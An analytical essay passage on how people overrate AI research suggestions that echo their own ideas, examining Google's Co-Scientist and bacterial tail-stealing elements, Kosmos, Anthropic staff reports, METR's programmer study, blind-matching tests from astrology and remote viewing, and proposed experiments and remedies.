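Penadés studies pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria with the help of phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage keeps its DNA in a shell called a capsid and has a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Some of the pieces Penadés studies, called cf-PICIs (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands), make their own capsids but no tails. They are found in many species of bacteria, which was puzzling because any one kind of phage can infect only a narrow range of species.

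The team eventually found that bacteria carrying these elements burst and release capsids without tails. Outside the cell, a capsid can join a loose tail from any of several phages, and the tail determines which bacteria the capsid can enter.

In *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Penadés said the long delay happened because everyone in the field assumed that whatever leaves an infected cell is a complete particle with a tail. When capsids full of DNA failed to enter other bacteria, the team thought it had chosen the wrong recipients and tried more of them. Then a student deleted the dormant phages in one strain of *E. coli* one at a time. One deletion stopped the transfer completely, although the cells still made capsids. The team realised that one phage might switch the element on while another supplied the tails.

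Costa's laboratory was the first to try Co-Scientist, on a different problem. The researchers asked it how bacteria begin conjugation, in which they pass DNA directly to one another. The system returned five hypotheses that impressed Costa, but testing even the first would have taken months. Penadés was at the meeting and suggested asking a question whose answer they could check immediately. Levey gives the same reason for the choice in *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*.

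The team had kept its answer secret because it wanted to patent the use of these particles against bacteria. It had also written the answer down before the AI answered, so hindsight can't explain the match. This makes the case an unusually clean test of an idea left out of the prompt. However, the idea was a finished result backed by experiments, and most unstated ideas are much vaguer.

### What the system received and returned

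Co-Scientist runs many copies of Google's Gemini model, which propose hypotheses, debate them and rank them in a tournament. It can also search the web and scientific databases. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Imperial team gave Co-Scientist a page of background and two papers, and asked how cf-PICIs come to exist across so many bacterial species.

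One of the papers was the team's own, from 2023. Griffin (2025), in *Google’s latest AI upgrade gives scientists superpowers*, quotes the paper's description of how this family of elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". At the time, the team thought the elements could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. The paper therefore gave the system the fact that the elements use other phages' tails, but not the new answer.

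Two days later, Co-Scientist returned five hypotheses. The first was that the capsids interact with the tails of different phages. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer. Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* reports that Google said it did not.

The other four hypotheses had different fates:

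- **Conjugation and other routes.** The elements might also move by direct contact between bacteria. Nobody on the team had thought of this, and the laboratory began to investigate it. Penadés emailed Eduardo Rocha, an expert on both conjugation and these elements, who hadn't thought of it either.
- **Entry without a tail.** Proteins on the capsid might attach to bacteria by themselves. The team already had experiments showing that a tail is essential, so this was wrong.
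- **Insertion into the genome.** The elements might be unusually good at inserting themselves into the DNA of new hosts.
- **Helper phages and the environment.** Phages with a broad range of hosts, or conditions outside the cell, might help the elements spread.

Penadés thought some of the alternatives were reasonable but irrelevant, because they would apply equally to related elements that had not spread as widely. In TechSpot's more generous account of a BBC interview, all four made sense.

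The team gave the same question and background to other AI systems of the time, including ChatGPT and the ordinary version of Gemini, and none answered correctly. One came close by suggesting that the capsids use a single type of tail that works on many species. Penadés rejected this because it would apply to any element that borrows tails. After the team posted its results online, at least one system found the paper and still answered wrongly.

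### How impressive was the match?

Because the result was kept secret, the system could not have looked up the answer, but the question and the attached paper could still have cued the match. The question was about how the elements reach new species, the attached paper was about stolen tails, and phage biologists have known for decades that the tail determines which bacteria a phage can infect. Together, these facts make it easy to guess that the elements use different tails.

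A hint makes the match weaker evidence of ability. Suppose a system with real scientific skill would rank the right mechanism first in 60% of such tests, while a system that only recombined nearby papers might do so in 5% without hints. The match would then be 12 times as likely from the skilled system, and someone who first thought the two equally likely should become 92% sure that the system is skilled. If the paper about stolen tails raised the weaker system's chances to 30%, the match would be only twice as likely from the skilled system, and that person should be 67% sure. These percentages are invented, and the strength of the actual hint is a matter of judgment.

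Some evidence suggests that the input didn't give the answer away. The other AI systems received the same input and failed, and the team took a long time to see what followed from the 2023 paper even though they had written it. But Co-Scientist spent two days searching and comparing hypotheses, so it may have outperformed the other systems more because of this extra work than because of better judgment. Griffin suggests that Co-Scientist succeeded because it missed the apparent restriction to phages in the same cell, which had held the humans back.

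The number of guesses matters less here than it would for an ordinary chatbot's list, because the system ranked the right guess first. A random order would have put it first only one time in five.

The number of such tests is a more serious problem. In the podcast, Penadés described a second one that received far less attention. His team had asked why plasmids, small loops of DNA in bacteria, usually lack the short sequences that would let phages carry them around, and had concluded in unpublished work that moving too much would harm the plasmids. Penadés said Co-Scientist's hypotheses were "pretty cool" but wrong. Most of the literature treats mobile DNA as selfish, so the system looked for things that would prevent plasmids from moving and neglected ways they might benefit from staying put.

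In the known tests on questions with secret answers, the AI therefore succeeded once and failed once. Two tests can't establish a success rate, since one success in two is compatible with almost any rate from 1% to 99%. But a reader who hears only about the success will misjudge how often to expect another.

The second test also undermines one of Penadés's explanations for the match in the first. He said the system was "not biased", unlike experts who assume that particles have tails. But on the plasmid question, the system followed the most common assumption in the literature, while the team departed from it. Co-Scientist seems to have had biases too, though different ones from the team's, which can be useful.

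The team's next step shows how easily a researcher can lead a system to an idea it had missed. Penadés said the team was telling the system that it had ignored the possibility that plasmids are less selfish than people think, and asking for its answer with that possibility included. If the system then proposed the team's explanation, the match would be cued. The team would know this because it had typed the hint, but someone who heard about the final answer months later might not.

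### What the match left out

The AI's hypothesis was specific enough that it could have been wrong, unlike the vague remarks that produce the Barnum effect. Penadés could recognize his own idea in the words "different tails". Still, he and his colleagues supplied much of the detail that made the idea a discovery.

Their paper explained that cells release capsids without tails and that the two parts join outside. Co-Scientist proposed neither step, giving what Penadés called "the final picture" without explaining how the process worked. But it did suggest studying two proteins, the adapter and the connector. The team already knew that these proteins determine which tails a capsid can accept, so the match is more impressive than the headline hypothesis alone would suggest.

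The team then challenged the system to explain how a capsid could pick up a different tail if particles always leave the cell complete. Penadés described the reply as "crap" and concluded that the system didn't understand the process it had proposed. It had connected facts that fit together but couldn't defend the connection.

This exchange matters for judging how much the suggestion would have helped. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay about AI agents from Google DeepMind, which built the system, presents the match as an insight that would have saved the team years if Penadés could have gone back in time. The essay doesn't mention the system's poor second answer. A team that didn't yet know the solution would have raised the same objection in earnest and, without a good reply, might have dropped the idea and moved on to the other four.

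The team might have tested the idea anyway. Penadés said that all five hypotheses were very easy to test and that progress was quick once the team had the right idea. He thought other biologists would find the mechanism obvious as soon as they heard it. So the suggestion could have been extremely valuable to a team that was still stuck.

Costa was more cautious about the time saved. He guessed that perhaps half of the team's experiments would have failed instead of 90%, saving six months or a year. When the podcast's hosts asked which experiments the team would have skipped, he found it hard to say, and said scientists tend to forget the failed ones. Any estimate of the time saved depends on remembering those failures and on imagining how the team would have treated a suggestion it didn't yet know was right.

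The suggestion that matched the team's own idea contributed almost nothing to their discovery, and the experimental manuscript didn't change. The match gave the researchers some reassurance and a striking demonstration of the system's ability, which became a second paper. The conjugation hypothesis, which they hadn't already thought of, gave them something new to investigate.

### How the story changed in the telling

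The published accounts agree on the main facts but differ in emphasis. Costa told the BBC that the main hypothesis was "a mirror of the experimental results", according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). On the podcast, where they had an hour to explain, he and Penadés listed what the hypothesis didn't cover.

In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (*Cell*, 2025), Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues assess all five hypotheses and compare the system with other models. They say some of the hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories, and they call AI a "creative engine". On the podcast, however, Penadés said that the system had so far been connecting dots more than thinking of anything completely new.

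In the developers' fuller account in *Nature*, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) write that the system had "only minimal background information" and that its finding "precisely matched the primary discovery". The background was small, at one page and two papers, but one of those papers was about stealing tails. The finding precisely matched what the capsids do but didn't address how they do it. By July 2026, the account in *Conjecture Machines* had reduced the input to a description of the problem, with no mention of the 2023 paper.

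None of these accounts is false, but each omission makes the match look more independent or more complete than it was. Readers need the missing details to judge how surprising the match was. Penadés and Costa also co-authored the *Nature* paper. Penadés had received no funding from Google, according to Griffin, and his frankness about the system's failures is a good reason to trust his account.

### Reports about unfamiliar suggestions

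Clare Bryant, who studies infectious diseases at the University of Cambridge, had a different experience with the same system. She gave it a summary of a grant proposal about flu in birds and humans, and it returned some hypotheses she had already considered and some she hadn't. According to Google DeepMind's *Finding the molecular switches behind new infectious diseases* (2026), the unfamiliar ones were the most thought-provoking.

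Her report is a counterexample to the claim that researchers are always most impressed by their own ideas. It also fits the survey of scientists, who rated familiar hypotheses as less novel. Judging whether a suggestion is "thought-provoking" is close to judging what it adds, and a hypothesis she had already considered could add little.

After winning the grant, Bryant gave the system the full proposal. Reading the output, she had an "a-ha" moment about a protein she hadn't been considering, though it was connected to several signalling pathways that already interested her. That connection may be why she found the suggestion exciting, and it could mean that the hypothesis was good or merely that it was easy for her to accept.

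She then added unpublished material, and over several exchanges the hypotheses narrowed from proteins to particular amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Each exchange gave the system more of her thinking to work from. A good collaboration should work this way, but it makes it harder to tell who contributed what.

Bryant estimates that her laboratory will do in six months what would normally take two to three years, if the system has led her to the right targets. That was not yet known when Google DeepMind published her account, because her team was still building the cells for testing the targets. The two-to-three-year figure is also an estimate, since nobody did the work without the system.

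Gary Peltz's report on the same system is easier to check because he had committed to his own choices beforehand. Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, or scarring. He chose two, and Co-Scientist suggested three. In tests on small clusters of human liver cells, two of the system's drugs showed promise and neither of his did, although more published evidence supported his. An expert who overrated suggestions that matched his own ideas would have had little reason to report this result.

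The comparison is still very small. If two of the five drugs were going to work regardless of who chose them, both would have been on the system's list 30% of the time. Steven O'Reilly, of the biotech company Alcyomics, told reporters that the system's drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis. Peltz's tests therefore support the claim that the system chose well more than the claim that it found something new.

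The developers also had biomedical researchers judge answers without knowing which system had produced them. The researchers ranked the output of Co-Scientist and three other AI models on 11 of the difficult research goals they had written. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36; random ranking would have given each system an average of 2.5. The researchers rated its ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

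These scores are much more restrained than the testimonials, partly because companies publicise their most enthusiastic users. Another reason is that a ranking compares AI systems with one another, so experts impressed by all four would still have to put one last. The experts also wrote down their own best guesses before seeing any output, but the average scores combine answers that resembled those guesses with answers that didn't.

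### When a discovery is a repeat

Kosmos, an AI system from Edison Scientific, analyses data and reads papers for hours without supervision. In *Kosmos* (2025), Mitchener and colleagues present seven discoveries. Three reproduced findings that human researchers had already reported in manuscripts the system didn't consult while working. They describe the other four as new.

The three repeats show that the system could reach a correct conclusion from the data, because the answers were already known. For the same reason, they can't show that it moved those fields forward. The four new findings could be real contributions, but there was no earlier result to check them against. The combined total of seven discoveries therefore measures neither the system's accuracy nor its contribution.

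Mitchener and colleagues also report that, on average, collaborators judged one long run of Kosmos to be worth about six months of their own research time. A scientist whose finding Kosmos had reproduced could make this estimate by recalling how long the work had taken her. That is a sensible measure of how much work Kosmos did, but it isn't time saved, because she had already spent it. Her estimate could also be too low if she forgot the detours, or too high if she counted them all, since a colleague starting today would avoid most of them.

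### Staff reports as safety evidence

AI developers also use such reports to judge how much AI is speeding up their own research. If models could do much of the work of building better models, progress might accelerate and safety measures might not keep up. Anthropic therefore asks its staff what its models can do and includes the answers in system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks.

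Anthropic surveyed 16 of its employees about Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Even if the 16 were a random sample and had all given the same answer, as many as a fifth of their colleagues might have disagreed. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't correct the error if most of the staff misjudged the model in the same direction.

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, reported that staff put their productivity gain at about fourfold. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what they meant by it. Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her week writing code, and the model makes that part four times faster. She might honestly report a fourfold gain. But her week's work now takes 70% of the time it used to, so she gets only about 1.4 times as much done. If she uses the spare time for analyses she wouldn't previously have thought worth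 doing, her output rises further, but its value rises by less.

Anthropic also followed up claims that the model had made important research contributions. It found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had first described or different in kind. This is consistent with some of the enthusiasm coming from suggestions that matched people's own ideas. An engineer might describe a promising approach, watch the model carry it out well, and tell colleagues that the model had made a discovery, even though the idea was hers.

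But there are other explanations. People may have spoken before anybody had tested the result properly, overlooked a colleague's part in the work, or been excited about a new model. Impressive claims also tend to shrink in a follow-up that starts with them, because it leaves out the contributions that nobody noticed.

Underrating AI's contribution matters as much for safety as overrating it. If hindsight leads enough engineers to report that the model added nothing, a company will underestimate how much research its models can do. The two errors could also cancel out in the average, which would then look reasonable but describe few people's experience.

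The clearest measurement of a gap between reported and actual benefit comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, so the programmers had overestimated the time saved by about 40 percentage points.

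The slowdown is out of date because the programmers were using tools from early 2025. The error in their estimates is more relevant because they made it after finishing the work, and time is a simple thing to estimate. But that error doesn't show that people overestimate by the same amount with current tools, or that someone who reports a fourfold gain has gained nothing.

A programmer might think AI saved time because it suggested the solution she had in mind, because typing less felt easier, or because she didn't count the minutes spent waiting for it and correcting its code. METR's experiment can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that programmers were responding to suggestions that matched their own ideas. Anthropic's follow-up can't separate them either, because it didn't compare suggestions that matched people's existing ideas with equally good ones that didn't.

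Repeating the experiment has also become harder. METR's later data pointed towards a speedup, but many programmers left out tasks they were unwilling to do without AI. If AI helped most on those tasks, the experiment would understate its benefit. The programmers' reluctance shows how much they value AI but doesn't measure the time it saves them.

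## How can the effect be measured and reduced?

Researchers could measure the effect by having people record their ideas, then randomly giving them AI suggestions that either match those ideas or don't. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did something similar with medical diagnoses, but they measured people's confidence in their own answers, not their opinion of the AI's suggestion. Several remedies make people less likely to accept a wrong suggestion, but fewer help them judge what a suggestion added, because that requires a record of what they thought beforehand.

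### An experiment that would isolate the effect

Suppose 400 psychologists read about the memory exercise that worked in one study and failed in another. The experimenters have already collected several one-sentence AI suggestions about what caused the different results, such as sleep, age or time of day, and kept only those that independent experts rated about equally good.

A random half of the psychologists write down every explanation that has occurred to them and how likely they think each one is. The experimenters store these notes where the psychologists can't edit them and no AI can read them. An assistant then flips a coin for each psychologist to decide whether she reads a suggestion that matches her favourite explanation or one that matches nothing she wrote.

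The same suggestion will match some psychologists' ideas and not others', so those who wrote "sleep" and those who wrote "age" can rate the same two sentences. Any difference in quality that the experts missed should then largely cancel out.

Each psychologist rates how likely the suggestion is to be true, how new it would be to her field, and how much it added to her own thinking. The last rating is the easiest to check, because it can be compared with her note. If she wrote "sleep" in the note and then says the AI gave her the idea, she is overrating its contribution.

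She presumably wrote "sleep" because she found it plausible, so the experimenters should compare her truth rating with the probability in her note. Suppose she gave sleep a 40% chance and knew that a coin would decide whether she saw a match. A one-sentence suggestion with no new argument then gives her no reason to change that estimate. If people in her position move from 40% to 50% on average, they have become 10 percentage points too confident. Psychologists who read an unmatched suggestion should also rate their own explanation again, in case people become surer just by thinking about it for longer.

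Writing an idea down may change the ratings, so the other 200 psychologists read and rate a random suggestion without writing anything. Nobody knows which of them had thought of sleep, but the share should be about the same as among the writers. Suppose 30% of the writers wrote "sleep" and rate the sleep suggestion 5.5 out of 7 for insight, while the other writers rate it 4.5. If writing makes no difference, the psychologists who wrote nothing should rate it 4.8 on average. A higher average would suggest that writing lowers ratings, either by weakening the effect of a match or by making people harsher on everything. A suggestion that almost nobody had written down would help distinguish these explanations, because only general harshness could lower its ratings.

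The experimenters also use the second group to measure hindsight. After the ratings, they ask people in this group whether they had already thought of the suggestion themselves. If 50% say they had thought of sleep, but only 30% of the writers had written it down, about two-fifths of those claims are probably false memories.

About 130 writers would usually be enough to detect an effect of half a standard deviation, which is about the size Lu and Yin found for reliance on an AI model. An effect half that size would require about 500 writers, so this experiment could miss it. Participants would also have to rate carefully. Bao and colleagues tested whether scientists understood the rating scales, and excluded 22.1% of participants' responses based on this and other checks.

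### Picking the true match from among decoys

Blind matching is a simpler way to test whether a match is as close as it feels. A judge sees the true match among several decoys and tries to pick it out.

*Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983; published in *Nature* in 1985) used this method to test whether people could recognise themselves in a horoscope. Astrologers wrote personality descriptions based on volunteers' birth data. Each volunteer read three, their own and two written for other people, and chose the one that fitted best. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and the astrologers predicted that volunteers would choose correctly at least half the time. Of the 83 volunteers, 33.7% picked their own description.

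Another 94 people chose from the same sets of descriptions, none of which was about them. Each shared a star sign with the volunteer whose set they read. If people chose a description because it was flattering, or because it sounded like a typical Leo, this control group should do the same. It picked the volunteer's description 44.7% of the time, which Carlson attributed to chance. Without a control group, a score that high from the volunteers might have looked like modest support for astrology.

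Carlson drew no conclusion from the volunteers' failure, because they also struggled to recognise their own results on an established personality test. They picked the right results from three sets 44.6% of the time, compared with 42.0% for controls. They may have found the graphs hard to read, or people may be bad at recognising accurate descriptions of themselves. A judge's failure to find a match is therefore informative only if the judge can find a match that is known to exist.

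Carlson also had to discard ratings of the individual sections of each description, such as relationships and career, because volunteers nearly always preferred every section of the description they had chosen overall. In the psychologists' experiment, ratings of truth, novelty and contribution could likewise all reflect a single overall impression. Asking different people for each rating would avoid this.

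Blind matching can also go wrong when the judges have clues. In the 1970s, the physicists Russell Targ and Harold Puthoff reported that people could describe distant places by "remote viewing". One person travelled to a location while another stayed behind and tried to describe it. A judge then matched transcripts of the descriptions to the locations and did far better than chance.

Marks and Kammann (1978), in *Information transmission in remote viewing experiments*, repeated the experiments and could not confirm the effect. They also found that the original transcripts contained dates and remarks about earlier sessions, which revealed the order of the visits. The judge had a list of the locations in that order. According to Marks (1982), in *Remote Viewing Revisited*, judges in New Zealand who had only the lists and these clues matched the transcripts to locations as accurately as the original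 judge had. In one transcript, for example, the viewer mentioned noticing "the pumpkin field", so that session must have come after the visit to a pumpkin patch.

Puthoff and Targ disputed this explanation in *Information Transmission in Remote Viewing Experiments* (1979). They reported that the psychologist Charles Tart had removed the clues from nine transcripts and that a new judge still matched seven of them, which would happen by chance about once in 10,000 attempts. But Marks and Kammann had given five edited transcripts to two judges, who did no better than chance, and Marks reports that well-controlled experiments by other teams found no effect. Outsiders couldn't check Tart's editing, because the team still hadn't released the transcripts in 1982. The clues were enough to produce the original results, so those results are not evidence of remote viewing.

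Marks also recalls visiting a location just after someone had tried to describe it, and finding the resemblance between the description and the place compelling and sometimes eerie. A user who compares an AI's answer with her own idea is in a similar position, because she knows which idea the answer is supposed to match.

Researchers could use blind matching to test whether an AI had picked up cues about users' ideas. Suppose 24 psychologists seal their hunches about the memory studies. Six suspect sleep, six age, six the time of day and six the room. Each asks a chatbot about the studies in her own words, without stating her hunch. A judge then reads each answer and guesses which of the four hunches the psychologist held. If the chatbot had no cues, the judge should be right about 6 times out of 24, even if the chatbot suggests sleep to everyone. Twelve or more correct guesses would happen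 by chance only about 0.7% of the time.

Twelve hits would therefore be good evidence that the users' wording, files or stored memories had revealed their hunches to the chatbot. The researchers could repeat the test with the chatbot's memory switched off to see whether the hits disappear. They would first have to remove anything from the answers that could help the judge in other ways, such as quotations from the user's prompt. They should also include a few answers that plainly state the user's hunch, to check that the judge can recognise a match.

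Fewer than 12 hits wouldn't show that the chatbot had no cues. If cues raised the judge's accuracy from 25% to 40%, the judge would still score fewer than 12 hits on 24 answers about four times out of five.

### Answering first and slowing down

A user who writes down her own answer before reading the AI's has a record that hindsight can't change. But a match can still influence her. In most of the advisor experiments, people answered first, and agreement still raised their trust or confidence.

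Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion may help people more when the AI is wrong and disagrees with them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this approach in *To Trust or to Think* as one of three "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people stop and think. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Most had help from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Of these, some had to answer first, some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and some had to click a button to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

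When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. Those with a forcing function followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People without any AI found the right one 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing functions reduced the harm but didn't remove it. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the forcing functions made no reliable difference to accuracy. Answering first had no clear advantage over waiting or clicking.

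When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. People also tended to trust and like a design less if it helped them do better when the AI was wrong, so a developer who chose between designs by user ratings might reject the more useful one. However, users' dislike is sometimes justified, since *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can overload people and make their work worse.

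Showing people both sides of a question has had limited success. Recchia and colleagues ran an early experiment in which 192 people discussed hard questions with a chatbot, and half of them also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the AI alone. In their later experiment, people researched the AI's answers online, and the AI suggested questions to research. When the AI's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of these suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right one.

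None of these experiments tested whether slowing down reduces the effect of a match. Someone who waits 30 seconds may form an idea of her own and then be pleased to see the AI confirm it. It might help more to ask her which suggestions she hadn't thought of, since she is likely to skim those.

### Waiting for the result

In the advisor experiments, people who learned the right answers mostly stopped choosing an agreeable advisor over an accurate one. Paying people for accuracy can also make them more careful, although they don't learn from the payment which of their answers were wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could earn money for accuracy consulted and followed an AI less often, and were right more often.

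Finding out whether a research idea is good may take months. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how much opinions of an idea change after someone carries it out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each about how to get better results from language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their ideas and wrote short papers about the results. Expert reviewers had scored the ideas beforehand, and experts then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

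| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored reliably higher than the human ideas before anyone tried them, but their scores fell reliably more on every measure afterward. The human ideas ended up slightly ahead, though with only 43 projects this difference could be due to chance.

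Si and colleagues found that the first reviewers had often assumed a method would work, while later reviewers could see whether it had. The later reviewers also noticed missing comparisons and methods that needed a lot of computing power. Changes to the projects don't explain much of the fall in scores. In six AI projects, researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those projects didn't change the conclusions.

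The AI model dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The ideas also didn't come from the reviewers, and nobody recorded whether they resembled ideas the reviewers already had. The study therefore shows that experts can overrate an idea without having thought of it first.

The same method could measure the effect of a match. Reviewers would write down and seal their own ideas before scoring the AI's. Researchers would then carry out a random sample of matched and unmatched suggestions, and reviewers would score the results. If scores fell by 1.5 points for the matched suggestions and 0.5 for the others, the extra point would be a good estimate of the overrating. If they fell equally, the reviewers' preference for matches would probably have been justified. The main obstacle would be the time needed, about 100 hours per idea.

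### Changing who rates and what gets recorded

An easier option is to use raters who don't share the user's idea. They may judge the answer's truth more fairly because it doesn't confirm something they already suspected. But qualified raters of this kind are hard to find when most experts share the idea. Someone who holds a rival idea may also be too harsh, as Mahoney's reviewers were towards results that contradicted their views. Researchers could instead ask raters for their own ideas first and choose equal numbers who do and don't share the user's. These raters would still need to see what the user had thought before to judge what the answer added to her thinking.

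Counting every suggestion also helps, because people remember the ones that matched their own ideas. Suppose a researcher tests 100 suggestions from a chatbot. She had already thought of 20 of them, and 12 of those prove correct. Only 8 of the 80 new ones do. The matches were correct 60% of the time and the others 10%, so she has good reason to find the matches more believable. But the chatbot gave her only 8 correct ideas that she didn't already have.

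In practice, she would probably test the suggestions she already believed and ignore most of the rest. She shouldn't count the untested ones as failures, but a complete list would at least show how many she left untested. It can also protect the people who made the suggestions. Marks and Kammann suspected that the remote-viewing team had picked its published sessions from a longer series, and Marks later reported that they had withdrawn the accusation. A public list of every planned session could have settled the question from the start.

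When AI developers collect preference data, they could ask a small sample of users what answer they expect before showing them two answers. If independent raters consider the two answers equally good, but users choose the one containing their own idea 60% of the time, the reward model's scores include a bonus of about 0.4 for a match. Developers could leave out this bonus when they score new answers.

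No one has tested this remedy directly yet. Asking the question takes time and may reveal things users would rather keep private. It may also make users more committed to their first guess. If the system stores the guess where the chatbot can read it, the chatbot can use it as a cue. Developers would also need to check some answers against the facts, because an answer that contains the user's idea should be preferred if the idea is right and the other answer is wrong.

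### What a proof checker can settle

Mathematicians can sometimes settle whether an idea is true without asking anyone to rate it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

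They confirmed that the Lean statement of the hypothesis was correct, that the code ran without errors and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which also found no errors.

Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so human readers might have been too lenient with a proof that confirmed it. A proof checker applies the same fixed rules whatever the conclusion. People still had to agree that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, but the statement is short and many experts had already examined it. Few ideas outside mathematics can be tested this conclusively. The researcher who suspects contamination, for example, would have to test her samples, and the result could still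 be ambiguous.

The checkers couldn't determine who had contributed what, because they examined only the finished proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge and didn't mention Claude. Rubinstein describes the proof as "found with Anthropic's Claude", and Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge discovered it "working with Claude". Both descriptions would be accurate whether Claude had the central idea or worked out the details of Alpöge's idea.

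The same problem arose in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his progress with Alpöge and his interactions with OpenAI. Both projects used Lean, but *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), posted the next day on the blog Computational Complexity, said its author was still trying to understand what had happened. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) asks what should count as an AI discovery when it builds on earlier human research.

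To measure the effect, people need a record of the work, including dated notes, complete conversations with the AI and failed attempts. Reviewing the work can change people's accounts of it. When Anthropic followed up its staff's claims, it found smaller contributions than they had first described. A conversation log shows who first typed an idea, but a mathematician may have had the idea for weeks without typing it. Sealed notes written before the conversation would document some of these earlier ideas.

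Even a complete record can't show what Alpöge would have achieved without Claude. Researchers could estimate Claude's usual contribution by comparing how mathematicians do on similar problems with and without it, but they couldn't repeat the discovery of this particular proof.
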